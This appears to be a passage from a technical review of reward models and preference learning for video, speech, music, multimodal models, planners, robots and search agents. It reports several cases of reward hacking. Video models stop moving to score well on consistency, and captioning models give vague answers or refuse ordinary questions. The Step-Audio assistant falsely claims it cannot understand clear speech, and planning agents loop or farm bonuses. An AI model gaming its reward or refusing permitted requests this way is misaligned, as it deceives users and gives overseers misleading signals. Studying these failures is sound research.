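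On this evidence, rubrics mostly replace errors hidden inside one score with faults missing from a list. Rubrics are still worth using, because a developer can read the list and add to it. But someone has to keep looking at the model's failures and have the results judged by people or models that don't use the same list.

### Video models that stop moving

Developers can easily leave motion out of a video reward or penalize it by accident. They want consistency over time, so that a face doesn't change between frames, and they often measure it by how similar neighbouring frames are, which gives a frozen clip a perfect score.

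In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) made three damaged versions of each edited clip. Two held frames for longer, and one was completely still. They then scored all four versions with a typical mixture of rewards for following the instruction, preserving the original video and staying consistent. A damaged version scored highest in 97% of cases. Picking at random would give 75%, since three of the four versions were damaged. Without the consistency reward, the figure fell to 62%. Two learned video reward models scored a damaged version highest in 76% and 80% of cases, which is close to random.

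Twenty-five human raters had no such difficulty and preferred the original to the least damaged version in 96% of votes. When the researchers trained a video model on the mixture, its videos had 61% less motion but matched the text better. In a second video model, motion rose by 19%, so the loss of motion also depends on the model. Choosing the best of several ordinary clips caused no comparable loss, presumably because none of them was frozen.

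Other studies report similar losses. In *Reward-Forcing* (2026), applying ImageReward to random frames of a video cut the share of motion by more than 10 percentage points, because a model that scores one frame at a time can't measure movement. Even a reward with "motion quality" in its name may not help. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026), training on a mixture of rewards that included one of these lowered a measure of motion from 54 to 3. The survey *Video Generation Models* (2026) points out that overall ratings can also miss a brief fault, because one score covers the whole clip.

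One remedy is to reward motion directly. In the velocity-matching study, adding a reward for how far things move between frames raised both motion and overall quality. But a video model could earn such a reward by shaking the picture, so Li and colleagues gave their reward model the differences between successive frames as an extra input and trained it to rank real edits above both slowed clips and clips with random jitter. They also kept its scores close to those of the original reward model on ordinary edits. Without this constraint, the reward model became a motion detector, and its correlation with human quality ratings was 0.40 instead of 0.57. The finished reward model never ranked a damaged version first. Training on it kept motion at about its original level in one video model and raised it by 9% in the other.

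Su and colleagues kept training the reward model alongside the video model. With a fixed reward model, the reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74 in 1,000 steps while the motion score fell from 68 to 28. In their method, the reward model takes about ten training steps for each step of the video model. It learns to score good real videos above both the video model's latest output and poor real videos, so that it doesn't merely learn to tell real videos from generated ones. The generated clips need no new human labels. With this method, the motion score rose to 87, although image quality ended slightly below where it started. When the reward model was updated but the training left out a term that keeps generated videos close to good real ones, the motion score fell to 17 within 450 steps.

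### Correcting models that describe pictures

Models that write text about pictures typically err by mentioning things that aren't there. Having raters correct the text works well for this kind of error. If a model says a photo of two dogs shows three, a rater can change "three" to "two", and the resulting preference pair differs only in that word. Training on the pair then can't reward length or style by accident, as it could if the rater chose between two separate descriptions.

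Rewards can also train these models to ignore the picture. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts an answer as reward hacking if, for example, it is generic and ignores the picture, or refuses a question that has an ordinary answer. Vague answers and refusals contain few false statements, so a reward that only penalises errors will favour them. A developer can test whether a model is using the picture by swapping in one that should change the answer and checking whether the answer changes.

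## Training speech and music models, and reward models for several modalities

A rater can skim a text or glance at a picture, but has to hear a recording from beginning to end. Comparing two 50-second dialogues takes at least 100 seconds, and by then the rater may have forgotten parts of the first one. Sound also has several qualities that can conflict. A spoken reply can have the right words but a flat voice, or a lively voice but the wrong mood, and a song can be cleanly recorded but dull.

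### When clearer speech sounds worse

Developers often measure speech with a program instead of a listener. For the word error rate, a speech recogniser transcribes the generated speech, and a program compares the transcript with the text that the model was supposed to speak:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words in the text

If a speech recogniser gets one word wrong and misses another in a 40-word reply, the error rate is 5%. This measures whether the words are clear, but not whether the voice sounds human. Seed-TTS, a speech generator, slowed down and pronounced everything more distinctly when its reward included the error rate. This lowered the error rate but made the speech less natural. The speech sounded better when its error rate was close to that of human speech than when it was as low as possible. A developer could therefore stop rewarding improvement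 once the error rate matches that of human speech. If the recogniser gets 3% of words wrong in human recordings, a voice at 1% would earn no more than a voice at 3%.

In a systematic review, *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications*, Broukhim, Shen and colleagues (2025) screened about 500 papers and found only 30 (6%) that applied preference learning to audio. The search also returned many papers on other subjects, so the 6% is not a share of all audio research. The field was clearly small, although one person did the screening and the search, from March 2025, misses the newer work described below.

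Half of the 30 papers were about recognising emotions, mostly by learning to rank clips. The nine papers on generating audio all date from 2021 or later. Of the 11 projects that used modern training methods, only four used human judgments. Others relied on automatic scores or created preference pairs by rule, for example by treating a sad voice as better than a neutral one when the prompt asked for sadness. Such pairs are easy to produce, but a model trained on them may learn to exaggerate the emotion.

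The review found that few papers discuss reward hacking. Besides Seed-TTS, its main example is Step-Audio, a voice assistant that learned to ask users to repeat themselves or to claim that it couldn't understand clear speech. Its developers added these replies as rejected answers when they next trained the reward model. The lack of other reports is only weak evidence that reward hacking is rare, because a project that checks its results with the same automatic scores it trains on would probably miss it.

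### Learning from 300,000 listeners' votes

*MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024) was the first large attempt to train a music model on people's preferences. It started from Google's MusicLM, which produces music as a sequence of audio tokens and so can be trained much like a language model. Google let the public use MusicLM on a website, where each prompt produced two 20-second clips and the user could give a trophy to the better one. The site didn't tell users what to listen for. The researchers kept only votes from people who had listened to both clips, which left 300,000 preference pairs.

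A reward model trained on 285,000 of the pairs predicted the user's choice in 60% of the remaining pairs. The researchers' colleagues also matched users' choices on 60% of 156 pairs. As with the comparisons of research reports, a model could predict users' choices more accurately than the colleagues did.

The researchers also used two automatic rewards. One measured how well the music matched the prompt, and the other predicted how raters would score the sound quality from 1 to 5. Experienced listeners then compared the trained models with the original MusicLM on 101 prompts.

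| Training reward | Wins against MusicLM, ignoring ties |
|---|---|
| Prompt match and sound quality | 83% |
| Users' preferences | 74% |
| Prompt match and sound quality, then users' preferences | 87% |

The model trained on all three rewards also beat the one trained only on the automatic rewards 66% of the time, so the users' votes carried information that the automatic rewards did not. That information was probably related to how the music develops, because the reward model's accuracy fell from 60% to 56% when it was given only 3 to 5 seconds of each clip. Removing the prompt made little difference to accuracy, and users chose the clip with the better prompt-match score only 51.6% of the time. They may still care about the prompt, since both clips came from the same model and may have matched it about equally well.

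The preference reward was the easiest to over-optimise. Over-optimising it took fewer than 2,000 training steps, while optimising the other rewards took around 10,000. Training on it for too long sharply reduced how well the music matched the prompt, so Cideron and colleagues used it last and for only 1,000 steps. They also note that the people who judged the results were not the users whose votes had trained the model. The researchers had told these judges to consider prompt match and sound quality, which may have favoured the automatic rewards.

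### A reward model that describes a voice before scoring it

Meta's Generative Speech Reward Model (GSRM) writes an analysis of a recording before scoring it. A single score doesn't show whether the problem with a voice is its pace, its pitch or something else. To train the model, Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues (*GSRM*, 2026) collected 6,579 synthetic dialogues, each rated by about seven people. The raters scored how human the speech sounded overall, along with its expressiveness, intonation, pacing, pronunciation and sounds such as breaths and hesitations.

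The researchers then made written explanations for the model to learn from:

1. A program finds each vowel in the recording and measures its pitch, loudness and duration. Vowels carry most of the melody and rhythm of speech.
2. GPT-4o reads these measurements with the transcript and lists the strengths and problems of each utterance.
3. GPT-4o then sees the human ratings and writes an explanation that leads from the list to those ratings.

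GSRM is a model fine-tuned to produce this whole text from the recording alone. Its explanations can help a developer find a fault, but they don't show why the raters gave their scores, because GPT-4o wrote the training examples to fit scores it had been given.

The table shows how well each method's scores correlated with the average human rating, for the speech system that supplied the training data and for 490 dialogues from another system.

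| Method | Same speech system | Different speech system |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, listening to the recording | −0.05 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the measurements | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Model fine-tuned to give scores only | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Predictor built on a model of audio quality | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| GSRM | 0.40 | 0.47 |

GSRM's main advantage is on the unfamiliar system, which matters because training changes how a model speaks. Removing the pitch measurements from the explanations lowered this correlation by more than 0.12, and removing the utterance-by-utterance analysis lowered it by about 0.08.

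Shen and colleagues say that GSRM approaches human consistency, and they treat 0.53 as the upper limit. That is the correlation between two random halves of the panel, each with three or four raters. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the full panel's average has a reliability of about 0.69. A perfect predictor of people's general opinion would therefore correlate with that average at √0.69 = 0.83, and one additional human rater at about 0.42. GSRM is roughly as good as one more rater, which is useful for what it costs but well short of a panel.

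GSRM was still good enough to improve a speech model. The researchers trained Meta's voice assistant on 9,200 spoken prompts, with GSRM scoring both the sound and the transcript of each reply. Human raters found the trained version more natural in 82% of comparisons and the original more natural in 12%. They also preferred the trained version's tone, pacing and intonation. However, the raters compared only how the replies sounded, so the test doesn't show whether the replies remained as accurate and useful.

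### Separate rewards for music, lyrics and prompt

WanSong, which Alibaba introduced in August 2026, generates songs of up to five minutes, with the vocals and accompaniment on separate tracks. It is a diffusion model trained on more than 6 million hours of songs. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report*, collected human preferences separately for musicality, lyric accuracy and match to the prompt, and trained a reward model for each.

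Chen and colleagues then trained WanSong with DPO, followed by ReFL, which uses the gradient of the reward model. DPO trains the model at every noise level, including the early, noisy steps when a song's overall structure forms. But its signal is imprecise, because it depends only on the difference between two songs and doesn't show how to improve either one. ReFL's gradient shows more exactly how to improve a song, but the method works only in the last steps, when little noise remains. It is therefore suited to fine details, and Chen and colleagues found it more vulnerable to reward hacking. Because DPO comes first, ReFL starts from a model that already produces well-structured songs.

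The researchers tested WanSong on 200 song prompts in Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean. The table compares it with commercial music generators.

| Measure | WanSong | Suno v5.5 | Suno v5 | Mureka v7.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musicality, SongBench scorer | 6.17 | 5.99 | 6.17 | 6.07 |
| Musicality, SongEval scorer | 4.55 | 4.28 | 4.56 | 4.51 |
| Musicality, Alibaba's scorer | 5.49 | 4.31 | 4.18 | 3.83 |
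| Match to prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Pronunciation errors | 7.4% | 9.9% | 22.8% | 12.7% |

WanSong has a large lead in musicality only on Alibaba's own scorer. The team argues that this scorer is more reliable because it learned from 80,000 human-annotated songs, compared with about 11,000 for SongBench and 2,000 for SongEval. That may be true, but if the scorer shares raters or data with the musicality reward, WanSong has in effect trained for this test. A blind listening test would be more convincing. The lead in pronunciation is clearer. The table omits WanSong before preference training, so it doesn't show how much the three rewards contributed.

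Separate rewards can also be computed automatically. In *MR-FLOWDPO*, Ziv, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 90,000 preference pairs from automatic scores for production quality, match to the prompt and musical consistency. They kept only pairs in which the winner was better on all three, so that a gain in one could not hide a loss in another. They also excluded clips with consistency scores above a limit, because silence and noise scored high on consistency too.

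Training a music model called MelodyFlow on these pairs raised its production quality score from 7.13 to 8.26 and made its tempo steadier. Its automatic score for prompt match fell from 0.29 to 0.27, and a measure of distance from real music rose from 4.96 to 11.26. But listeners preferred the trained model, even on prompt match. This suggests that a worse automatic score doesn't prove the music got worse, but is a reason to run a listening test.

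### One reward model for nine tasks

Maintaining separate reward models for text, pictures and sound is expensive, so researchers have tried to build one that handles all three. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark of 3,725 human-labelled pairs of outputs across nine tasks, along with training data and a reward model. Each test pair comes with a criterion in ordinary words, so which output is better can change with what the user wants. Three doctoral students in computer science labelled the pairs, and the researchers discarded those with conflicting labels, so the remaining labels are consistent but reflect a narrow group of people.

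The training data consists of 248,000 general preference pairs and 69,000 pairs with written criteria. GPT-4o wrote the criteria, and three other models checked them. When the reward model could also declare a tie, removing the 69,000 pairs from its training data lowered its overall accuracy from 65% to 59%.

The next table gives accuracy without ties, so guessing would score 50%. The middle column averages the other models tested, mostly general-purpose models from 2024 and early 2025. Only six of these models could process audio.

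| What the reward model judges | Other models | Omni-Reward's model |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers | 78% | 86% |
| Text answers about images | 69% | 73% |
| Text answers about videos | 74% | 79% |
| Text answers about sounds | 66% | 75% |
| Generated images | 65% | 67% |
| Generated videos | 67% | 73% |
| Generated 3D objects | 64% | 78% |
| Edited images | 58% | 66% |
| Generated sounds | 53% | 66% |

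Generated sounds were the hardest to judge, and the other models did barely better than guessing. Omni-Reward's model reached 66% even though its preference data contained no sounds or 3D objects. When ties were allowed, it scored 64% on generated sounds, compared with 22% for the model it started from, but much of that gain seems to come from handling ties, since the starting model already scored 55% without them. The researchers also chose the tie threshold that maximized their model's accuracy, an advantage that models answering in words did not have.

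### What music benchmarks add

All the generated sounds in Omni-Reward's benchmark came from one system, Tango, so the results may not carry over to songs. *CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models specifically on music. Thirty-one experts compared 4,027 pairs from 23 music generators, judging musicality separately from how well the music followed its instructions. When three annotators judged 500 of the pairs again, they matched the original musicality labels 75% of the time. This is well above MusicRL's 60%, so similar clips and an open-ended question, as well as differences in taste, probably contributed to the low agreement there.

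The table shows how often several reward models matched the experts' choices on musicality and the votes on Music Arena, a public comparison site.

| Reward model | Experts | Music Arena users |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Reward | 66% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 70% |
| SongEval's music model | 72% | 74% |
| CMI-RM, the researchers' music model | 78% | 73% |

The music models did best, and the accuracy of Omni-Reward's model on Music Arena was close to chance. CMI-RM had an advantage on the experts' pairs because it trained on other pairs from the same collection. Training on 110,000 pairs labelled by an AI model, Qwen3-Omni, first raised its accuracy on the experts' choices to 71%. Fine-tuning on about 6,600 human-labelled examples then raised it to 78%. A fairly small set of human labels can therefore improve a reward model trained mostly on AI labels.

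Even a specialised reward model can become outdated. In *TuneJury*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a music reward model on about 17,500 pairs of clips from four public collections of human judgments, and it correctly predicted 71% of unseen choices. People rated real recordings the most musical of five sources, but the model ranked them third, probably because most of its training pairs compared one AI clip with another. The model can also score all the music from a new generator too high or too low. The researchers corrected for this by adjusting the scores for each generator, which took about 4% of the data that retraining needed.

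Kim and colleagues also used TuneJury to steer two music generators. The weaker one, TangoFlux, earned a higher reward, matched prompts better and produced music more similar to real music. The other, a small version of Stable Audio Open, already scored well. Its reward still rose, from 0.16 to 0.40, but its music became less like real recordings and matched the prompts slightly less well. Kim and colleagues take this conflict between reward and realism as evidence that TuneJury captures real preferences. That doesn't follow, because a faulty reward could produce the same conflict.

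### Whether labels from one modality mislead in another

Jin and colleagues tested this directly by training versions of their reward model on only part of the data. The table gives each version's accuracy with ties allowed.

| What the reward model judges | Trained on text answers | Trained on images and videos | Trained on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | 74% | 52% | 75% |
| Text answers about sounds | 70% | 59% | 71% |
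| Generated images | 45% | 59% | 58% |
| Generated videos | 44% | 65% | 64% |
| Generated 3D objects | 50% | 68% | 68% |
| Generated sounds | 56% | 57% | 64% |

Training on labels for one task helped the model judge other tasks with the same kind of output. Training on text answers helped it judge answers about sounds, which are also text. Training on images and videos helped it judge 3D objects, which the benchmark presents as pictures from several angles. However, training on one kind of output could lower the model's score on another. Training on images and videos lowered its score on text answers from 61% to 52%, and training on text answers about images lowered its score on generated images from 47% to 41%.

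The version trained on everything was at least nearly as good as the others on every task. So one reward model can serve several modalities without much loss if it has labels for each kind of output. Developers may still need to collect labels for sound, because the benchmark doesn't test how natural a voice is and Omni-Reward's model did poorly on music.

Developers of a voice assistant should use text labels for facts and relevance and listeners' ratings for delivery, much as GSRM scores the transcript and the sound separately. They should also have listeners compare complete spoken replies, because listeners and readers often preferred different answers. About 500 such comparisons would be enough to estimate a reward model's accuracy to within roughly 4 percentage points.

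## Planning and control with rewards learned from imperfect feedback

An error in the learned reward can do much more damage in planning and control than when a language model answers a question. The language model gets one score for one answer, but a robot crossing a room or an agent searching the web takes tens or hundreds of actions.

Errors in a learned reward add up over many steps. If a reward model scores a pointless action 0.01 too high, repeating the action 1,000 times adds 10 points of unearned reward. With a discount factor γ, an error of e at every step adds up to e / (1 − γ), which is 100 times e when γ is 0.99.

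A planner also compares many plans and picks the one with the highest predicted return, often one that the reward model overrates. If 128 plans are equally good and the errors in their predicted returns are random with a standard deviation of 1, the chosen plan will be overrated by about 2.6 on average. Errors tend to be larger in situations that no rater has judged, so the chosen plan is especially likely to pass through those situations.

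An error in a learned reward may have no effect until developers reuse the reward in a place where different actions are possible. For example, if a cleaning robot's reward depends on how little dirt is visible, the robot may clean properly in a flat with bare floors but sweep the dirt under the rug in a flat that has one.

### Two accounts of what raters judge

Raters of robots and game-playing agents usually compare short stretches of behaviour, called segments. To fit a reward, the developer has to assume what makes a rater prefer one segment to another. The usual assumption is that raters judge the partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within the segment:

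P(A preferred to B) = σ(sum of r over A − sum of r over B)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to segments A and B. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge regret, which is how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best possible ones. Let V\*(s) be the highest expected return from state s, and Q\*(s, a) the expected return from taking action a there and acting optimally afterwards. Then

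regret = sum of [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)] over the segment

P(A preferred to B) = σ(regret of B − regret of A)

Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step it takes until it reaches a goal. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the first formula predicts that raters will choose between them at random. But each step away wastes 2 points, one for the step itself and one for the step needed to undo it. The segment that moves away therefore has a regret of 4 and the other has a regret of 0, so the second formula predicts that raters will prefer the segment that moves towards the goal 98% of the time.

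In another example from Knox and colleagues, one car speeds towards a brick wall and another scrapes a wall while escaping a crash. The first car has the higher partial return because it hasn't hit anything yet, but most people would prefer the second car's driving.

The two accounts also treat luck differently. Buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision even if the ticket wins, so it has positive regret but can have a high partial return. Suppose a gamble has an equal chance of winning a prize or losing 10 points, so it is worth taking only if the prize is above 10. Very consistent raters who judge outcomes will always prefer winning to not gambling, and not gambling to losing, whether the prize is 9 points or 11, so their choices don't show a developer whether the agent should gamble. Less consistent raters would reveal more, because they choose the better outcome more reliably when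 the difference is large. Raters who judge by regret do show whether the agent should gamble, because they prefer gambling when the prize is above 10, even if the gamble loses.

Knox and colleagues tested both accounts on paid online workers, who compared routes for a delivery vehicle on a grid. The regret account predicted their choices better and led to better policies. However, it assumes that raters can recognise the best action, which is doubtful for tasks they don't understand well. *SP3O* (2026) uses a rater model between the two, which includes future value without all of the regret account's assumptions.

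Developers can also influence how raters judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught one group of ten people to judge by partial return and another to judge by regret. Each group followed its method more closely than an untrained group did. Labels from the regret group also produced good policies more often, but labels from the partial-return group led to comparatively poor ones. When people learned a method in one game and then judged another, only the training in partial return carried over. The researchers suspect that learning to judge regret and then learning a new game was too tiring. Changing only the question that raters answered had some effect, though not in every setting.

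Another option is to show raters whole trajectories. If two trajectories start in the same state and run to the end, and outcomes don't depend on chance, both rater models predict the same choices. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole trajectories partly to avoid choosing the wrong rater model, but notes that this makes it harder to tell which steps caused a preference.

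### An advantage function mistaken for a reward

Most developers assume partial return, so it matters what they learn if raters really judge by regret. The answer involves the optimal advantage, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one available:

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

The best action in each state has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative one. Regret is the sum of these advantages with the sign reversed, so the regret formula becomes

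P(A preferred to B) = σ(sum of A\* over A − sum of A\* over B)

This is the partial-return formula with A\* in place of r. A developer who assumes partial return will therefore learn the advantage function and use it as if it were the reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, worked out the consequences.

Mistaking advantages for rewards does no harm if the learned advantages are exact. The advantages along a trajectory then sum to at most 0, and a policy reaches 0 only by taking a best action at every step, so the optimal policies are the same as under the true reward. Using the advantage even makes learning easier, because the best action is the one with the highest immediate score. The advantage is the true reward plus a potential-based bonus, with V\* as the potential. In 100 small grid worlds, a standard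 learning algorithm learned faster from the advantage than from the true reward. Knox and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why methods that assume partial return work well even though partial return describes people's preferences poorly.

An advantage function applies only to the environment where it was learned. Suppose a warehouse robot must walk round a shelf. The true reward subtracts 1 for each step, while the advantage penalises walking straight towards the shelf. If someone removes the shelf, a planner using the true reward will find the shortcut, but the old advantage function will still penalise it. A developer who wants a reward that works in other environments therefore needs the true reward. The known method for learning it from regret-based preferences has to re-estimate the optimal advantage every time the reward changes, which is difficult in complex tasks.

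### Why a planner may circle forever

Learned advantages are never exact, and one kind of error can't be detected by comparing segments of equal length. Suppose an agent can finish its task or circle back to where it was. The learned scores in this invented example are too high by 0.10 for every step:

| Action | Exact advantage | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| Finish | 0 | 0.10 |
| Circle for one step | −0.05 | 0.05 |

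Adding 0.10 to the reward at every step raises the total of any ten-step segment by 1, so the differences between segment totals stay the same. Both columns therefore predict the same preferences, and more comparisons of this kind can't show which is right.

An agent that simply takes the action with the highest score will finish, since 0.10 is more than 0.05. But a planner adds up future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, it values endless circling at

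0.05 + 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.99² × 0.05 + … = 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5.0

which is 50 times the value of finishing. With the exact advantages, circling forever would be worth −5.0 and finishing 0. In this example, any planner with a discount factor above 0.5 will choose to circle. The result resembles the boat in the lagoon, but the boat's score really did reward circling, whereas these raters preferred finishing. An error in the other direction can make an agent end the task as soon as possible, even by failing.

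To determine the constant, Knox and colleagues extend segments beyond the end of the task and assign a reward of 0 to each step after the finish. In the example, the learned total is 0.10 for finishing and then waiting two steps, and 0.15 for circling for three steps. The learned scores now predict that raters will slightly favour circling, but raters actually favour finishing, so training has to lower the scores.

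In 30 random grid worlds, this brought the highest score in each state closer to its correct value of 0, though not all the way. Without the extra steps, planning with the learned scores performed poorly.

The researchers then compared planning with taking the highest-scoring action in 1,080 runs on smaller grids. The results differed in 75 runs, and a simple rule correctly predicted which approach would do better in 73 of them. In the other two, both approaches were close to optimal. The rule is that the planner will never finish if any loop has a positive total score, which is bad if the task should end and good if it should continue. If every loop has a negative total, the planner will finish. It is therefore sensible to check a learned reward for loops with a positive total, although a program generated all the preferences in these tests. The researchers don't know what determines whether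 such loops arise, and they warn against relying on the rule.

Subtracting the highest score in each state from all the scores there removed the differences completely in 90 grids. But this could change the best policy if raters had judged by partial return, so Knox and colleagues advise against it. A developer who is confident that raters judge by regret can more simply take the highest-scoring action at each step, without planning. Another common solution is to give every trajectory the same number of steps, so that adding a constant to the reward at each step changes every trajectory's total by the same amount.

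### Three kinds of failure in an apple-collecting task

A planner can also fail by wrongly predicting what its actions will do. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) traced an agent's failures to separate parts of the system. The agent had to eat three apples in a simulated 3D arena without falling off the edge. One apple was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button.

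The agent planned with a dynamics model, a neural network that predicts what the agent will see after each action. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide the model's training data. Contractors also spent 10 hours drawing reward sketches, which are curves that show how well the agent is doing at each moment of a video. To plan, the agent generated 128 random action sequences of 100 steps, predicted the reward for each, and carried out the first 50 steps of the sequence with the highest predicted reward before planning again.

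The agent that used the planning method ate two apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell in about half of its attempts. A standard reinforcement learning agent with the true reward learned to eat all three apples, but fell more than 900 times while learning. All the falls during training with the planning method were contractors' mistakes.

The researchers also tried simpler feedback, in which contractors labelled moments as good, neutral or unsafe. With these labels, the agent barely managed to eat one apple, probably because only about 10 of the first 500 videos showed an apple being eaten. The sketches were more useful because they also rewarded getting closer to an apple.

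The remaining failures had three sources:

| Source | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Dynamics model | Apples shimmered in and out of existence, and long predictions sometimes dissolved into a jumble of colours |
| Reward model | The reward fluctuated, failed to rise steadily as the agent approached an apple, or, rarely, ignored an apple in plain view |
| Added bonus | The agent earned the bonus without eating an apple |

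The sketches gave high rewards for being near an apple, so the best plan under them alone was to stand beside an apple and never eat it. This could earn up to 63 points over a 100-step plan with the study's discount factor of 0.99. To make eating worthwhile, the researchers added a bonus of 100 points whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps. The fall was meant to show that the apple had disappeared because the agent had eaten it. But the reward also fell if the agent approached an apple and turned sharply away, and the agent could then look back and do this again for another 100 points.

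The reward model scored each image separately, so it couldn't distinguish an eaten apple from one that was out of view. A reward model with a memory of earlier images could have done so. Better sketches wouldn't have helped, because the contractors were right to give a low reward when no apple was visible.

To find the source of a failure, the researchers looked at the plans the agent had rejected. In one case, the agent turned away from a visible apple. One of the rejected plans went to the apple, but the reward model had not predicted a higher reward for it, so the failure came from the reward model and not from the search for plans. The researchers also ran the dynamics model from the point of failure to see how different actions changed the predicted reward. These checks were more informative than the reward model's error on held-out sketches, which was a poor predictor of the agent's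 performance.

Performance levelled off after about 250 sketches, so more feedback would probably not have helped much. Rahtz and colleagues suspected that most of the reward model's mistakes came from the dynamics model's blurry images. Video models have improved greatly since 2022, but sharper video would not have stopped the agent from exploiting the bonus.

### What raters believe the agent can do

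The regret account assumes that the agent will act optimally after each step, and a rater who makes the same assumption can recommend a dangerous route. Suppose a car gains 2 points for the time saved by taking a cliff road, but loses 50 if it falls off. A perfect driver would gain 2 points, while one who falls off 5% of the time would lose 0.6 points on average (0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6). If raters prefer the cliff road because they expect flawless driving, training will push a less capable car towards choosing it.

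In the study of raters' beliefs discussed earlier, Dandekar replaces the optimal advantage with the advantage under the policy that the rater expects the agent to follow. Under simplified conditions, if the rater misjudges the value of an action by δ, the trained policy's return falls by at most δ / (1 − γ). With a discount factor of 0.99, a misjudgment of 0.05 could lower the return by up to 5 points.

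The study tested this using simulated raters and a grid world with cliffs. The agent sometimes took a random action, and the raters' assumption about how often this happened could be right or wrong. The table shows the average return after training.

| Rate the raters assumed | Agent never random | Agent random 10% of the time | Agent random 30% of the time | Agent random 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
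| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Correct beliefs gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was the agent that acted randomly 10% of the time, which did better when raters assumed it was perfect. When raters assumed the two clumsiest agents were perfect, those agents took routes close to the cliffs and fell more often, although correct beliefs improved their returns by only 0.4 and 1.1 points. Underestimating a perfect agent did much more harm, reducing its return from 7.92 to as little as 1.71, so raters should not simply assume an agent is clumsy.

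In the human study, people watched a simulated car either drive well or drift across lanes and crash, while a control group saw no video. Each group had 46 people. They then compared 15 pairs of videos, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. Those who had seen the crashes favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving, and the difference was statistically significant. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, and the analysis included only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. This is reasonable evidence that beliefs affect preferences, though the effect was small.

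The study recommends showing raters recordings of the agent's current behaviour and updating the recordings as the agent improves. The recordings should be a representative sample. Showing only successes would make raters overconfident in the agent, and choosing clips to get the desired labels would be manipulation.

### Bad feedback or lack of ability in robots

When a robot fails after training on preferences, either the feedback was poor or the robot couldn't have learned the task from the data and training it had. In a simulation, a developer can find out which by training the robot with the true reward instead. If the robot still fails, better feedback wouldn't have solved the problem.

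Results from Yang and colleagues, who also examined the noisy labels for a simulated robot hand, allow a rough version of this comparison. Their method learned from stored recordings and 2,000 preference pairs, which a program labelled using the true reward. They compared it with five methods that had direct access to the true reward for a similar amount of data. The table gives scores out of 1,000 for a four-legged robot and for a point that must move to a corner of a square.

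| Task | Best method with the true reward | Yang and colleagues' method with preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, walking | 604 | 889 |
| Point, top left corner | 945 | 928 |
| Point, top right corner | 796 | 484 |
| Point, bottom right corner | 236 | 51 |

All the methods did badly on the bottom right corner, even with the true reward, mainly because the recordings included few visits to that part of the square. The top right corner was learnable, since one method scored 796 there. The lower score with preferences therefore suggests a problem with the feedback or how the method used it, although results varied widely between runs. Preferences gave a better result than the true reward for walking because the methods also differed. Yang and colleagues' method adjusted its representation of the environment to fit the task, while the others used theirs unchanged.

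A cleaner comparison kept the method the same and changed only the reward. On two tasks for a simulated walking robot, a reward fitted with Bradley–Terry led to much lower returns than the true reward, and the drop clearly came from the learned reward. Its predictions were bunched in the middle of the range, so it barely distinguished good situations from bad ones. Training directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, worked better than adding a reward model during training. It averaged 847 on the four-legged robot's tasks, compared with 714 when a reward model was added.

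Cutting the number of preference pairs from 2,000 to 200 reduced performance by about 10%. The method still outperformed the other methods when the researchers flipped 20% of the labels. Its advantage was smaller with human labels. In a simulated task of pressing a button with a robot arm, it succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 70% and 50% for two earlier methods.

Developers usually can't diagnose a real robot's failures by training it with the true reward, because nobody has written that reward down. They can instead have a person try the task by remote control, using only the robot's cameras and grippers. If the person also fails, the hardware is probably at fault. If the person succeeds, the developers can score the recording with the learned reward. If the successful attempt scores lower than the robot's failures, the reward is wrong. If the reward ranks them correctly, the problem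 is more likely to be in the policy, the dynamics model or the training data.

### Whole-task and step-level rewards for language agents

Language agents act by writing commands, calling software tools or searching the web. *ARBOR* (2026) reports that developers train search agents almost entirely on whether the final answer is correct, with a penalty for bad formatting. This reward is simple, but after a failed attempt, training makes the agent less likely to repeat its good searches as well as its bad ones.

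A whole-task reward provides no signal when every attempt in a GRPO group fails. If an agent succeeds 2% of the time and each group has eight attempts, about 85% of groups will contain no success. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) also finds that whole-task rewards are often too sparse for long searches, and describes additional rewards for finding useful evidence and using fewer searches.

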